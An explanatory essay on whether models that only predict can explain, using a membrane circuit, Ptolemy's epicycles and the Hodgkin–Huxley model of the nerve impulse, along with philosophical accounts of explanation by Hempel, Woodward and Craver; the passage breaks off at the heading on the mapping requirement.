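# Biophysical explanation and black-box prediction in neuroscience and machine learning: when does a model count as understood?

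## Predicting a system and explaining it

Neuroscientists build mathematical models of nerve cells and brains in two ways. A biophysical model describes a nerve cell in physical quantities, such as voltage, current and conductance, and derives the cell's behaviour from them. The other kind uses a flexible formula, today often an artificial neural network, which a researcher adjusts until its output matches recordings. Such a model may predict the cell's next response very well without showing how the response comes about. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether models of this kind explain anything. The dispute now has practical importance in neuroscience, where several well-funded teams are fitting very large networks to brain recordings. Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault argued the point in print in November 2026, as The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*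 (2026) reported.

### Neurons, models and networks

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. Its thin outer membrane insulates the salty solution inside the cell from the one outside. Ions, which are charged atoms, are present in unequal amounts on the two sides, and this creates a voltage across the membrane. In a typical neuron at rest, the inside is around 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) negative relative to the outside. Input from other neurons or current from an experimenter's electrode raises or lowers this voltage. When it rises past a critical level, the neuron fires a spike, or nerve impulse, in which the voltage rises and falls again in about a millisecond. A neuron's spikes all look much alike, so according to *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, part of the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, information can be carried only by the presence or absence of a spike, not by its shape.

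In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher of science Craver describes a model as a procedure that turns inputs into outputs in roughly the way the real system does. The behaviour the modeller wants to account for, such as the time course of a spike, is called the phenomenon. Most models contain parameters, numbers that the formula leaves open. Fitting a model means choosing the parameter values that bring its output closest to the measurements, usually by minimising the average squared error.

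A model that fits its data well may still predict new data poorly. For example, a polynomial with ten free coefficients can pass exactly through ten measurements taken at different times, noise included, and be far off on the eleventh. Researchers therefore set some observations aside while they fit the model, then score it on these held-out data. A common score is explained variance, the share of the variation in the measured responses that the model predicts.

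An artificial neural network is a formula with a great many parameters, organized as layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to the next layer. The units are named after neurons, but they have no membrane or voltage. Training a network means fitting its weights to examples. A computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats the process with more examples.

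The right answers can come from the data itself rather than from a human. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, describe the now standard method, in which the computer hides part of the data, such as a word in a sentence or a stretch of a neural recording, and trains the network to fill it in. A foundation model is a large network trained this way on broad data, which researchers then adapt to many narrower tasks. One of Serre and Pavlick's examples is Centaur, which predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of held-out participants, whose data were not used to fit the model, better than classical cognitive models did.

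### Mechanistic, phenomenological and black-box models

A mechanistic model derives a phenomenon from the parts of a system, what they do and how they fit together. Biophysical models do this for nerve cells. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), Harvard biologist Bence Ölveczky describes the ideal as breaking a system into parts, then accounting for each part and for how they all interact. This worked in the retina, where Ölveczky could follow signals from the light-sensitive cells to the output cells and break a complicated computation down into simple steps.

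A phenomenological model reproduces a phenomenon without making any claim about what produces it. One of Craver's examples is Balmer's formula, which gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, in ångströms, as 3645.6 × n²/(n² − 4) for n = 3, 4, 5, … For n = 3, it gives 6562, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. The formula doesn't mention atoms or electrons, and it doesn't explain why the lines fall where they do.

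Craver calls such models "complete black boxes" because they reveal nothing about the underlying mechanism. But Balmer's formula itself has no hidden steps, and anyone can work through it by hand. The term "black-box model" is more useful when reserved for a model that is fitted to data and whose inner steps are hidden, or visible but not understood. A large trained network is the usual example. Even here, as the neuroscientist Thompson points out in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, the label depends on what one wants to know. Researchers can inspect every weight and every unit's activity, and they know the exact mathematical function that the network computes. If they still feel that something is missing, they must want something other than the function.

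Working models often mix the types. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model of a neuron, described in the textbook Neuronal Dynamics, the slow rise and fall of the membrane voltage follows from the laws of electricity. The model then adds a spike whenever the voltage reaches a fixed threshold, without deriving the spike.

### Prediction, explanation, understanding

To predict an observation is to say correctly what it will be before it comes in. People can use a barometer to forecast sunshine, but nobody thinks the barometer explains the sunshine.

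Craver holds that an explanation describes what is responsible for the phenomenon, and so shows when the usual pattern would change or break down. Craver concedes that examples like the barometer cannot prove this, because a stubborn opponent could insist that Balmer's formula does explain hydrogen's spectrum. Craver replies that someone who has the explanation can answer more questions of the form "what if things had been different?" and can better control the system through interventions, which are deliberate changes to one part of it. This defence brings explanation closer to prediction than the barometer example suggests, because the benefit of having an explanation is then correct predictions over a wider range of circumstances, which people who care only about prediction also want.

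Thompson treats understanding as something a person or a scientific field achieves, and an explanation as a description whose quality depends on how it relates to the phenomenon, regardless of who reads it. An explanation can therefore be complete without giving anyone understanding. A complete description of every part of a brain region would contain the whole explanation, but people could not keep track of so much at once. Craver calls such descriptions in general "utterly unilluminating to human beings". A person can also fully understand a theory that is false.

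In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, the neuroscientist Zador (2026) emphasizes compression. A theory is a short description of a much larger body of observations, and because it is short, people can run it in their heads. This is close to intelligibility, the property of a model that lets a person work out its main consequences without running it on a computer. Zador adds that running a model in one's head produces the feeling of understanding. But that feeling is poor evidence of understanding. Thompson quotes Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from "the pleasure of misunderstanding".

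### A patch of membrane

A very small system shows the difference between a fitted curve and a derived one. Inject a steady current I into a patch of membrane, too weak to cause a spike, and record how far the voltage V moves from rest. Because the membrane insulates, charge piles up on it, as on a capacitor of capacitance C. Because it insulates imperfectly, some charge leaks through, as through a resistor of resistance R. The injected current has nowhere else to go, so it must equal the sum of the two flows:

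I = V/R + C × dV/dt

At first V is zero, nothing leaks, and all the current charges the membrane. As the voltage rises the leak grows, until it carries the whole current and the voltage stops changing. The solution of the equation is

V(t) = IR(1 − exp(−t/RC))

The voltage levels off at IR. The product RC is the time constant, which is how long the voltage takes to cover about 63 per cent of the distance to its final value. If R is 100 megohms, C is 100 picofarads and I is 0.1 nanoamperes, the voltage approaches 10 millivolts with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. These figures are realistic. Stony Brook University's *The RC Circuit*, a page from a neuroscience textbook, uses 127 megohms and 78 picofarads, which also give a time constant of about 10 milliseconds.

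Someone who has never heard of capacitors could fit the same recording by trying a few shapes and settling on a curve that rises to a height A with a time constant T. The fit gives A = 10 millivolts and T = 10 milliseconds. On held-out recordings from the same membrane with the same current, the fitted curve and the circuit model explain the same fraction of the variance, because they trace the same line.

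If a drug then opens more of the pores through which ions leak, halving R, the circuit model predicts a steady-state voltage change of 5 millivolts with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. It also predicts that the voltage will start rising at the same rate as before, 1 millivolt per millisecond, because the initial slope is I/C and the drug changes neither I nor C. The fitted curve still predicts 6.3 millivolts at 10 milliseconds, when the membrane now reaches only 4.3. Neither A nor T is expressed in terms of resistance, so the curve has to be fitted again to new recordings.

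Both models use the same formula, but the symbols in the circuit model stand for things in the membrane, so an experimenter knows which of them a drug will change. If the current is known, the circuit model also lets the experimenter calculate the membrane's properties from the fitted numbers. The resistance is A/I, and the capacitance is T divided by the resistance. If the current is unknown, these values can't be determined, because a membrane with half the resistance and twice the capacitance, under twice the current, would yield exactly the same trace. Identifiability is the question of whether the data single out one set of values or leave several that fit equally well, and mechanistic models face it as much as any others.

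An empiricist, someone who judges models by their success on new observations, has good reason to call the drug comparison unfair, because the curve was fitted to data from only one value of R. If a flexible curve is fitted to recordings at many resistances, with R as an input, it will capture how height and time constant both grow in proportion to R. It will then correctly predict the response at 50 megohms without any theory of membranes.

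This is correct, but the richer fit copes with changes in R only because someone thought to vary R. Coping with changes in capacitance and current would require recordings at many values of those too, and ten values of each of the three make a thousand combinations. The circuit model covers all of them from a single trace, but only while the membrane behaves like the circuit. At ten times the current, the formula gives a smooth climb towards 100 millivolts, whereas a real neuron would fire spikes. A large enough set of recordings would include those spikes, and a curve fitted to it would reproduce them. To derive them, the modeller needs a better account of the membrane, which Hodgkin and Huxley supplied for the nerve impulse in 1952.

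### Ptolemy's epicycles

Ptolemy's model of planetary motion, from the second century AD, is the standard historical example of prediction without explanation. Seen from the Earth, a planet drifts against the stars but occasionally stops and moves backwards for a while. In Ptolemy's model, the planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves along a larger circle, the deferent. When the planet passes through the inner part of the epicycle, its backward motion is faster than the centre's forward motion, so the planet appears to reverse. The model's predictions had errors (in 1504 Mars was nearly two degrees from its predicted place), but they were good enough for astronomers to rely on Ptolemy's methods for well over a thousand years. But as Craver says, nobody now believes that the circles explain why the planets move.

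Epicycles are also extremely flexible. Hanson's *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960) proves that enough of them can match practically any repeating path. Each circle has an adjustable radius and rotation speed and adds one term to a sum called a Fourier series. A finite number of circles can approximate any continuous closed path of finite length, even a square, with an error below any chosen limit. Ponce Campuzano's *Tracing Closed Curves with Epicycles* reproduces a later demonstration in which 1,000 circles trace the outline of the cartoon character Homer Simpson. If a scheme can fit any path, its fit to the path of Mars is no evidence that Mars moves on circles.

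Historians who have gone through the medieval and Renaissance tables have found no trace of multiplying epicycles, although Zador writes that the old astronomers predicted well "by stacking epicycles". Ptolemy's scheme had few circles, and they depended on one another, so improving the fit in one place spoiled it elsewhere. A scheme this constrained can succeed only if it captures something real, and Ptolemy's did, so the astronomers were not fitting curves blindly. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the line from the centre of the epicycle to the planet always stayed parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun. Ptolemy's model included this coincidence but did not explain it. In a Sun-centred model, the lines stay parallel because the epicycle is the Earth's own yearly orbit, projected onto the planet.

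Zador also writes that accuracy barely improved when Newton's theory took over, and that the gain lay in compression, with one law covering orbits, falling apples and tides. The theory did achieve that compression, but it also improved prediction. Kepler's ellipses had already improved on the circles, and in the 1840s astronomers used Newton's law to work out, from irregularities in the path of Uranus, where an unseen planet had to be. Neptune was found within about a degree of that position. Circles fitted to the path of Uranus would have reproduced the irregularities without showing where to look for another planet. The story therefore supports the opponents of prediction less than they usually think, since Newton's theory also predicted new observations better, including some of a kind that Ptolemy's methods could not have predicted.

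### Two positions

Empiricists hold that a model should be judged by how well it predicts new observations. Supporters of this view in neuroscience want to train large general-purpose networks on vast amounts of brain data, and expect these networks to outperform hand-built solutions. *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity*, published in The Transmitter, argues for this approach.

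On the first-principles view, a phenomenon is explained only when someone has derived it from underlying parts or laws. On this view, a fitted model, however accurate, is one more regularity that needs to be explained.

Either approach works for the patch of membrane, because its circuit has only two components and an afternoon's recording could cover most of what might happen to it. But nobody can record the brain under every condition that matters, and nobody has its full circuit or could hold it in mind. After the success with the retina, Ölveczky turned to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and found complex behaviours so hard to explain in the same way that he asked whether neuroscience needs a new concept of understanding. Serre and Pavlick have the opposite worry, that researchers will replace a brain they do not understand with a network they do not understand either. Can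 a model merely fitted to data ever explain what it predicts? And what must a model of either kind provide before scientists can say that they understand the system, or even the model?

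## The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse

The standard model of the nerve impulse combines laws of physics with curves fitted to recordings. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, two physiologists at Cambridge, published it in 1952 and won a Nobel Prize for the work in 1963. The model closely reproduces the impulse in a squid's nerve fibre. Philosophers still disagree about whether it explains the impulse, and both sides quote Hodgkin and Huxley.

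### The voltage clamp

Most physiologists in the early twentieth century accepted Julius Bernstein's 1902 proposal that the resting membrane lets only potassium ions through and loses this selectivity during a spike, so that the voltage across it collapses to about zero (Brown, 2022, *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*). In 1939 Hodgkin and Huxley recorded from inside a squid's giant axon, the long fibre along which a nerve cell's spikes travel, and found that the inside became positive during a spike. In 1945 they published four possible explanations, "all of which were wrong", according to Huxley (2002) in *From overshoot to voltage clamp*.

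A spike is hard to analyse because the membrane's voltage and its permeability to ions change together. The voltage affects how easily ions cross the membrane, and the current they carry changes the voltage. The voltage clamp, which Hodgkin and Huxley first used in 1948, breaks this loop. An amplifier compares the membrane voltage with a value the experimenter chooses and passes whatever current keeps the two equal. While the voltage is constant, none of this current goes into charging the membrane, so it measures the flow of ions. A wire along the inside of the axon keeps the voltage the same over the whole length. Few nerve fibres are wide enough to take such a wire, but the squid's giant axon is about half a millimetre across.

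When Hodgkin and Huxley raised the voltage in a sudden step, a brief inward current was followed by an outward current that lasted as long as the step. They repeated the step after replacing the sodium in the sea water with choline, an ion that hardly crosses the membrane. This removed the early inward current but left the late outward one. From the two records they could calculate how much current sodium and potassium each carried at every moment. In *The Components of Membrane Conductance in the Giant Axon of Loligo* (1952), they also suddenly returned the voltage to rest to see how the currents shut off.

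In *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) also conclude from the clamp experiments that the membrane's permeability depends on the voltage across it and not on the current through it. They could make the sodium current run outwards instead of inwards by lowering the sodium concentration outside, and at a fixed voltage the current followed the same time course in either direction.

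### The current balance

The patch of membrane in the previous section had a capacitor and a single leak. The squid axon needs three paths for ions: one for potassium, one for sodium and a small leak for the rest, mainly chloride. The total current through a square centimetre of membrane is

I = C × dV/dt + g_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + g_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + g_L (V − V_L)

Here V is the voltage in millivolts above rest (the 1952 paper uses the opposite sign). Conductance is the inverse of resistance, and g_K, g_Na and g_L are the maximum conductances of the three paths, in millisiemens per square centimetre (mS/cm²). The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and set the fraction of the maximum conductance that is available at a given moment.

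The framework of this equation comes from physics. As in the simpler patch, the first term is the current that charges the capacitor. Each of the other terms is Ohm's law, a conductance multiplied by a driving voltage. The driving voltage is the distance from the ion's equilibrium potential, at which the ion has no net tendency to cross in either direction. The Nernst equation gives that potential from the concentrations on the two sides:

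E = (RT/zF) × ln(concentration outside / concentration inside)

where R and F are physical constants, T is the absolute temperature and z is the charge on the ion. At 6.3 °C, the temperature for which Hodgkin and Huxley wrote their formulas, a tenfold difference in concentration balances about 55 millivolts. In their model the equilibrium potential of potassium is 12 millivolts below rest and that of sodium 115 millivolts above it.

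A living membrane need not obey these laws in such a simple form, and the squid's obeyed them only approximately. When the voltage changed suddenly, the current changed almost in proportion, as Ohm's law predicts. Hodgkin and Huxley treated the membrane as a perfect capacitor, though it was not quite one. When they changed the potassium concentration outside the membrane, potassium's equilibrium potential shifted less than the Nernst equation predicts.

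### The fitted conductances

Hodgkin and Huxley saw "little hope" of calculating from first principles how the conductances change, so they looked for simple formulas that matched the voltage-clamp records. After a step up in voltage, the potassium conductance rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off. After a step back down, it starts to fall immediately.

A fourth power reproduces both shapes. If n climbs exponentially from near zero, n⁴ hardly moves at first, because the fourth power of a small number is tiny. If n decays exponentially towards zero, n⁴ does too, only four times as fast. They therefore made the conductance proportional to n⁴ and let n obey

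dn/dt = α_n (1 − n) − β_n n

where the rates α_n and β_n depend only on the voltage. They also offered a physical picture, while warning that it was unlikely to be correct. Suppose that potassium can cross the membrane only where four charged particles are all in a certain position. Then n is the proportion of particles in that position, and n⁴ is the chance that four independent particles are there together. Particles move into position at the rate α_n and out of it at the rate β_n.

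To find the two rates they analysed records from several axons, plotted the results against voltage and drew smooth curves through the points. In events per millisecond, the curves are

α_n = 0.01 (10 − V) / (exp((10 − V)/10) − 1)

β_n = 0.125 exp(−V/80)

The formula for α_n resembles one that a physicist had derived for charged particles moving in an electric field, but the resemblance does not hold in detail. For β_n, Hodgkin and Huxley chose the simplest expression that fitted the data reasonably well.

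At rest, V is 0, so α_n is 0.058 and β_n is 0.125. The variable n stops changing when gains equal losses, at α_n/(α_n + β_n), or 0.318. The greatest potassium conductance is 36 mS/cm², so the resting conductance is 36 × 0.318⁴, about 0.37 mS/cm². Clamping the membrane 50 millivolts above rest changes the rates to 0.407 and 0.067. Then n approaches 0.859, and the conductance settles near 19.6 mS/cm², more than fifty times its resting value. The conductance rises slowly at first, gaining 0.9 in the first half-millisecond and 1.9 in the fourth. It reaches 2.7 after one millisecond, 6.4 after two and 15.4 after five. When the clamp returns the voltage to rest, the conductance drops from 19.6 to 12.5 within a millisecond, and to 8.3 in the next.

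Sodium conductance rises much faster and then falls again while the voltage is still high. A single variable with a more complicated equation could have described this, but Hodgkin and Huxley found it easier to use two simple ones. The variable m behaves like n but is about six times as fast at this voltage, and h runs the other way, falling when the voltage rises:

dm/dt = α_m (1 − m) − β_m m, with α_m = 0.1 (25 − V) / (exp((25 − V)/10) − 1) and β_m = 4 exp(−V/18)

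dh/dt = α_h (1 − h) − β_h h, with α_h = 0.07 exp(−V/20) and β_h = 1 / (exp((30 − V)/10) + 1)

In the model's physical picture, sodium crosses the membrane where three activating particles are in place and a fourth, blocking particle is absent, so sodium conductance is proportional to m³h. The maximum possible conductance is 120 mS/cm², but at rest m is only 0.05, and the actual conductance is about 0.01 mS/cm². After a step to 50 millivolts, it peaks near 21 mS/cm² within a millisecond. By then h is already falling, and after five milliseconds the conductance is little more than 1 mS/cm².

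### A spike, step by step

Once the clamp is off and no current comes from outside, I is zero, so the voltage must change at the rate that makes the four terms sum to zero. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated the resulting voltage by hand, in time steps as short as a hundredth of a millisecond.

Suppose a brief shock lifts the voltage by 15 millivolts. Within a fraction of a millisecond m rises, and sodium flows in and lifts the voltage further, which raises m again. After a shock of only 6 millivolts, the outward currents outweigh the sodium current and the voltage sinks back to rest, whereas 7 millivolts is enough for a full spike. In a full spike, the voltage climbs to around 100 millivolts above rest, a little short of sodium's equilibrium potential. Meanwhile h has been falling and n rising, more slowly than m. The sodium current fades, potassium flows out and the voltage comes down. It dips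 below rest, towards potassium's equilibrium potential, because n takes several milliseconds to fall back. During this refractory period, until h and n have recovered, another shock produces a smaller spike or none.

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the constants entirely to clamp records, without using any of these spikes, and did not adjust them afterwards. To calculate how fast a spike travels, they assumed a constant speed, put a guess into the equations and solved them. A wrong guess sent the voltage towards plus or minus infinity, and only one speed brought it back to rest. That speed was 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 measured in the same fibre. The model also accounts for an axon firing when an inhibiting current stops. If the voltage stays 30 millivolts below rest for long enough, n falls to 0.04 and h rises to 0.99. When the current stops, little potassium flows out to oppose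 the sodium current, and a spike follows, as it often did in real axons. But the calculated peaks were too sharp, and the model exchanged too much potassium across the membrane with each spike, for which Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation.

This is a harder test than prediction on ordinary held-out data, because the model was fitted to membranes whose voltage an amplifier controlled and then used to predict the behavior of membranes whose voltage was free. The exact formulas for the rates contributed little to this success. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk, whom Craver quotes, remarked that lookup tables could have described the conductances, and Hodgkin and Huxley calculated their spikes from tables of the rates at intervals of one millivolt. But a table of recorded clamp currents would not have been enough. The voltage changes continuously during a spike, so the model needs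 a rule for how earlier voltages affect the membrane's later behavior. The variables n, m and h provide that rule, under the substantial assumption that three numbers can summarize the effect of the membrane's entire history.

### "An empirical description"

Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that the agreement with experiment did not show that their equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of how the permeability to sodium and potassium changes over time. They added that "equations of very different form" could no doubt have described the clamp data equally well, and would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour as successfully. The agreement was therefore not evidence for the particles they had in mind.

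Hodgkin and Huxley were more confident in the next paragraph of the paper. They considered it established that fairly simple changes in permeability, driven by voltage, are "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena that the equations fit. This is consistent with the previous passage, because they claimed to have explained the spike by changes in permeability, but not to have explained the changes themselves.

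Huxley repeated in his Nobel lecture, which Craver cites, that other formulations might have fitted the voltage-clamp results. Craver also cites a 1992 memoir in which Hodgkin recalled how their aim had shrunk. The mechanism was not identifiable from electrical data alone, which could reveal only very general facts about the molecules involved, so he and Huxley "settled for the more pedestrian aim" of finding a simple set of equations. Even the exponent in n⁴ was a compromise. A fifth or sixth power might have better matched the delayed start of the rise in potassium conductance, but they did not think the improvement worth the extra complication.

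### What ion channels confirmed and corrected

Ions cross the membrane through channels, which are proteins with a water-filled pore. In the late 1970s physiologists began to record from single channels with the patch clamp, in which a fine glass pipette isolates a tiny piece of membrane. The current through one channel jumps at random between zero and a fixed value as the channel opens and closes.

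In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, Levy compares the 1952 guesses with later findings. The potassium channel has four subunits that change shape as it opens, which matches the fourth power in their equation. Hodgkin and Huxley had also suggested that their particles might move from one side of the membrane to the other, which the subunits do not do. Craver calls such matches "fortuitous", and the history of the exponent supports this. If Hodgkin and Huxley had preferred a closer fit to their data, they would have chosen a fifth or sixth power, which would not have matched the number of subunits.

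The m³h term matches the sodium channel less closely. The channel is a single protein with four similar sections, not three. The equations also treat activation and blocking as independent, but blocking depends partly on activation. The idea of a separate blocking part was sound. A piece of the channel protein moves into the mouth of the pore and plugs it, an arrangement physiologists call a ball and chain.

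Another inference from 1952 has held up better, and it did not depend on the choice of exponent. At low voltages, the sodium conductance grows by a factor of 2.7 for every 4 millivolts. If a single elementary charge moved across the membrane, thermal physics would require about 25 millivolts for the same growth. Hodgkin and Huxley concluded that whatever opens the path must behave as though it carried about six charges. Later work confirmed that a channel opens by moving a large charge, and Levy counts the estimate as accurate. Hodgkin and Huxley therefore did learn something about the molecules from their electrical records, but they learned it from a physical argument about the steepness of the curve, not from the quality of the fit.

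### A sketch, a law or an abstraction

Craver considers the model without the channels a mechanism sketch, an incomplete description with gaps where parts or activities should be. The equations for n, m and h describe how the conductances change but not why, and Craver compares them to Ptolemy's circles. On this account, physiologists could explain the spike only after they had discovered how channels work.

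The comparison with Ptolemy fits the variables n, m and h but not the whole equation. Experimenters can remove the sodium outside an axon, which eliminates the inward sodium current but leaves the potassium current in place, so those terms of the equation stand for separate things in the membrane. No similar experiment was possible on a single epicycle. Craver concedes much of this, directing the charge of being merely phenomenological mainly at the three variables and granting that the equations "carry considerable explanatory weight" when combined with the circuit diagram and knowledge of membranes and channels.

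Craver also objects that equations do not distinguish causes from effects. The pendulum formula can be used to calculate the length from the period as easily as the period from the length, although only the length is a cause. This is true of the equations alone, but voltage-clamp experiments show the direction of influence, because the experimenter sets the voltage and the conductance changes in response. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, similarly argues that the model is "both causal and, in an important sense, explanatory", and disputes the claim that its inventors thought otherwise.

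Another defence appeals to physical law. On the covering-law view, explaining something means deducing it from general laws and particular conditions. Craver (2008), in *Physical Law and Mechanistic Explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley Model*, admits that the model looks like a "dream case" for this view, since features of the spike follow from laws of physics and chemistry once the conditions are given. But he is arguing against the philosopher Marcel Weber, who holds that biological explanations in some sense get their explanatory force from physics. Weber (2008), in *Causes without Mechanisms*, argues that the model is explanatory despite its curve fitting and false assumptions about particles, because its generalisations are invariant, meaning that they still hold under some interventions, and because the model is modular, meaning that one relationship can change without disturbing the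 others.

If the sodium concentration outside the axon is halved, sodium's equilibrium potential falls by about 17 millivolts, according to the Nernst equation. The potassium terms in the Hodgkin–Huxley model stay the same, and the calculated spike shrinks. Real spikes also shrink, and they disappear in sea water without sodium, as Hodgkin and Bernard Katz had already shown in 1949. Craver judges explanations by whether they can be used to answer such what-if questions, and the model predicts the effect of this change without any new fitting.

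The stronger claim, that physical law explains the spike, is less convincing. The same laws hold for a membrane with fixed conductances, which produces the smooth curve of the previous section but never a spike. The spike depends on how the conductances respond to voltage, which Hodgkin and Huxley had to measure.

Levy objects to the word "sketch" because a sketch has gaps that should be filled, whereas an abstraction omits detail that would not help. On Levy's reading, the model deliberately describes the membrane in little detail, as a large number of gates that are each either open or shut and respond to the voltage independently. The membrane's conductance is the sum of the conductances of the open gates. Each gate opens at random, but with many gates the total is almost smooth. If each of 100 gates is open half the time, the number open typically differs from 50 by about 5, or 10 per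 cent. With 10,000 gates, it typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, or 1 per cent. The variables n, m and h can describe this total without any information about what a gate is made of.

Levy finds some evidence for the picture in the 1952 paper. Hodgkin and Huxley had ruled out the main alternative, in which charged molecules carry sodium across the membrane. Such carriers would have produced a large outward current before the inward one, but none appeared. Temperature strongly affected how fast the sodium conductance rose but had little effect on its maximum, as one would expect if warmth makes gates move faster without changing their number. Patch-clamp recordings later confirmed the picture. In 1980 Fred Sigworth and Erwin Neher added up several hundred recordings from single sodium channels, and the sum resembled the current through a whole cell. They could do this without knowing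 the channel's structure.

This account is generous as history. Levy acknowledges that Hodgkin and Huxley never set out the picture systematically, and that Hodgkin recalled having at first hoped to find the molecular mechanism. They left out the structure of the channels mainly because they did not know it. The picture also does not follow from the equations, which would fit equally well a membrane that had no gates and whose permeability changed smoothly everywhere. The single-channel recordings therefore added something that the model lacked, though Levy is right that it was not structural detail. Anyone who knows how single gates open and shut can derive the behaviour of the whole membrane without knowing the shape of the protein.

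In *Is the Hodgkin-Huxley Model an Incomplete Explanation of the Action Potential?*, Singam and Saraswat side with Craver, arguing that only mechanisms give scientists control over real nerve impulses and that abstract features are useful for other purposes, such as simulations. This overstates the case, since an experimenter can use the model to control a spike by changing the sodium concentration outside the cell, the temperature or the injected current. The model is incomplete for other interventions, because it does not help predict what a mutation in the channel protein will do or which molecule would fit into the pore and block it.

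Another point in the model's favour is that it applies across species. Schaffner (2008), in *Theories, Models, and Equations in Biology*, argues that biological theories are collections of prototype models which researchers extend by analogy from one organism to another, and treats the Hodgkin–Huxley model as an example. Levy counts Bogen among the critics of the model as an explanation, but in *The Hodgkin-Huxley Equations and the Concrete Model*, Bogen (2008) also attributes much of the equations' importance to their use in applying results from the squid to other neurons. In 1971, for instance, John Connor and Charles Stevens described neurons of sea slugs and their relatives with the same kind of equation plus an extra potassium current. The current balance carries over from one neuron to the next, but the fitted rates usually have to be measured again, as Hodgkin and Huxley expected.

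Much of this dispute depends on which phenomenon the model is supposed to explain. The model derives the spike from changes in conductance but only describes those changes. Levy distrusts settling the dispute this way, because anyone can redefine the phenomenon afterwards to suit a model. But Hodgkin and Huxley made this distinction themselves in 1952, before the dispute began. Craver's verdict is correct for the conductances but not for the spike.

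### Electrical and acoustic theories

A small group of biophysicists doubts that the nerve impulse is fundamentally electrical. Temperature changes and small mechanical changes accompany a spike, and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations do not cover them. According to the acoustic theory, the impulse is a pulse of density that travels along the membrane, rather like a sound wave, as the membrane's fatty molecules briefly change physical state. In this theory, the change in voltage is one of several effects of the pulse. Drukarch and Wilhelmus (2026), who want the two camps to cooperate, describe this in *Spark or Sound* as a minority view that mainstream researchers largely ignore.

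Drukarch and Wilhelmus attribute the lack of contact between the electrical and acoustic camps more to different ideas of explanation than to any specific scientific disagreement. Supporters of the electrical theory want a mechanism, and regard the impulse as explained when they can say which channel proteins open and close, and in what order. Supporters of the acoustic theory want a covering law, and would regard the impulse as explained when they could derive all its features, electrical or not, from general principles of thermodynamics. Neither group is satisfied by the other's kind of explanation.

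The diagnosis explains why the two sides misunderstand each other, but it makes the dispute sound less factual than it is. Spikes disappear when the sodium outside the cell is removed, and patch-clamp recordings show single channels opening and closing. The electrical theory accounts for both directly, and an acoustic theory must also account for them, whatever its supporters count as an explanation. Drukarch and Wilhelmus allow that voltage-gated channels may be necessary for spikes in living cells, though they add that channels alone do not make a cell excitable. The heat and movement are real, and a full account of the impulse would have to include them, but their absence from the electrical model does not show that a density pulse produces the spike.

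## The demand that a model's parts match real parts

Craver judges the nerve impulse model by a general rule. He and other philosophers known as mechanists hold that a model explains how a system works only if elements of the model stand for real parts of the system. They developed this rule in response to the failures of an older account, which treated explanation as a kind of deduction.

### Explanation as deduction

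Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the covering-law view its standard form in 1948. As Povich (2015) summarises it in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, an explanation is an argument. Its premises include at least one law of nature and some particular conditions, and its conclusion describes the phenomenon. For example, Ohm's law, the resistance of a membrane patch and the current injected into it together imply the voltage at which the patch will settle. On this view, explaining the voltage means showing that someone could have predicted it.

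The barometer is a problem for this account. Whenever the barometer drops sharply, a storm follows, and it dropped sharply this morning, so a storm will follow. This argument has the form the account requires, but the barometer's drop doesn't explain the storm, because low air pressure causes both. A defender of Hempel could reply that the first premise isn't a law, since it fails for a broken barometer.

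That reply doesn't work for the flagpole, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science discusses alongside the barometer. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and a pole casts a 10-metre shadow on level ground, the pole must be 10 metres tall. The calculation is correct and uses a genuine law, that light travels in straight lines, but nobody would say that the pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow. Using the same trigonometry to deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height does explain why the shadow is that long. Both deductions are valid, so an explanation needs more than deduction.

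### Woodward's test

In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward proposed that an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. He meant differences produced by an intervention that changes one thing and leaves everything else alone, apart from the effects of that change. Making a pole taller lengthens its shadow, but shading more of the ground does not make the pole taller. Similarly, pushing down the needle of a barometer does not bring on a storm. Siegel and Craver (2023) point out in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that the storm would come even if someone had smashed every barometer.

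Some models that leave out all the parts pass this test. Craver's example is Snell's law, which gives the angle of a light beam after it passes from water into glass. Anyone who changes the incoming angle can use the law to calculate the new path. The law therefore explains why a particular beam bent by the amount it did, but not why light bends at all when it enters glass.

Siegel and Craver make the same point with the gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a given amount of gas. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. Warming the gas from 20 to 50 °C at constant pressure increases its volume by about 10 per cent, so the law helps explain the pop. But if Anna asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates in symbols what she wants explained. The answer has to mention molecules, which move faster in a warmer gas and hit the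 walls harder.

Siegel and Craver distinguish etiological explanations, which trace the causes that led up to an event, from constitutive explanations, which show how the parts of a system produce its behaviour. Mechanists such as Craver accept Woodward's test for both kinds, but require information about parts only in constitutive explanations. Woodward and another critic, Michael Rescorla, had taken mechanists to deny that the gas law explains anything. The narrower requirement is easier to defend, but it means that one cannot tell whether a formula is explanatory without knowing which question it is supposed to answer.

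### The mapping requirement

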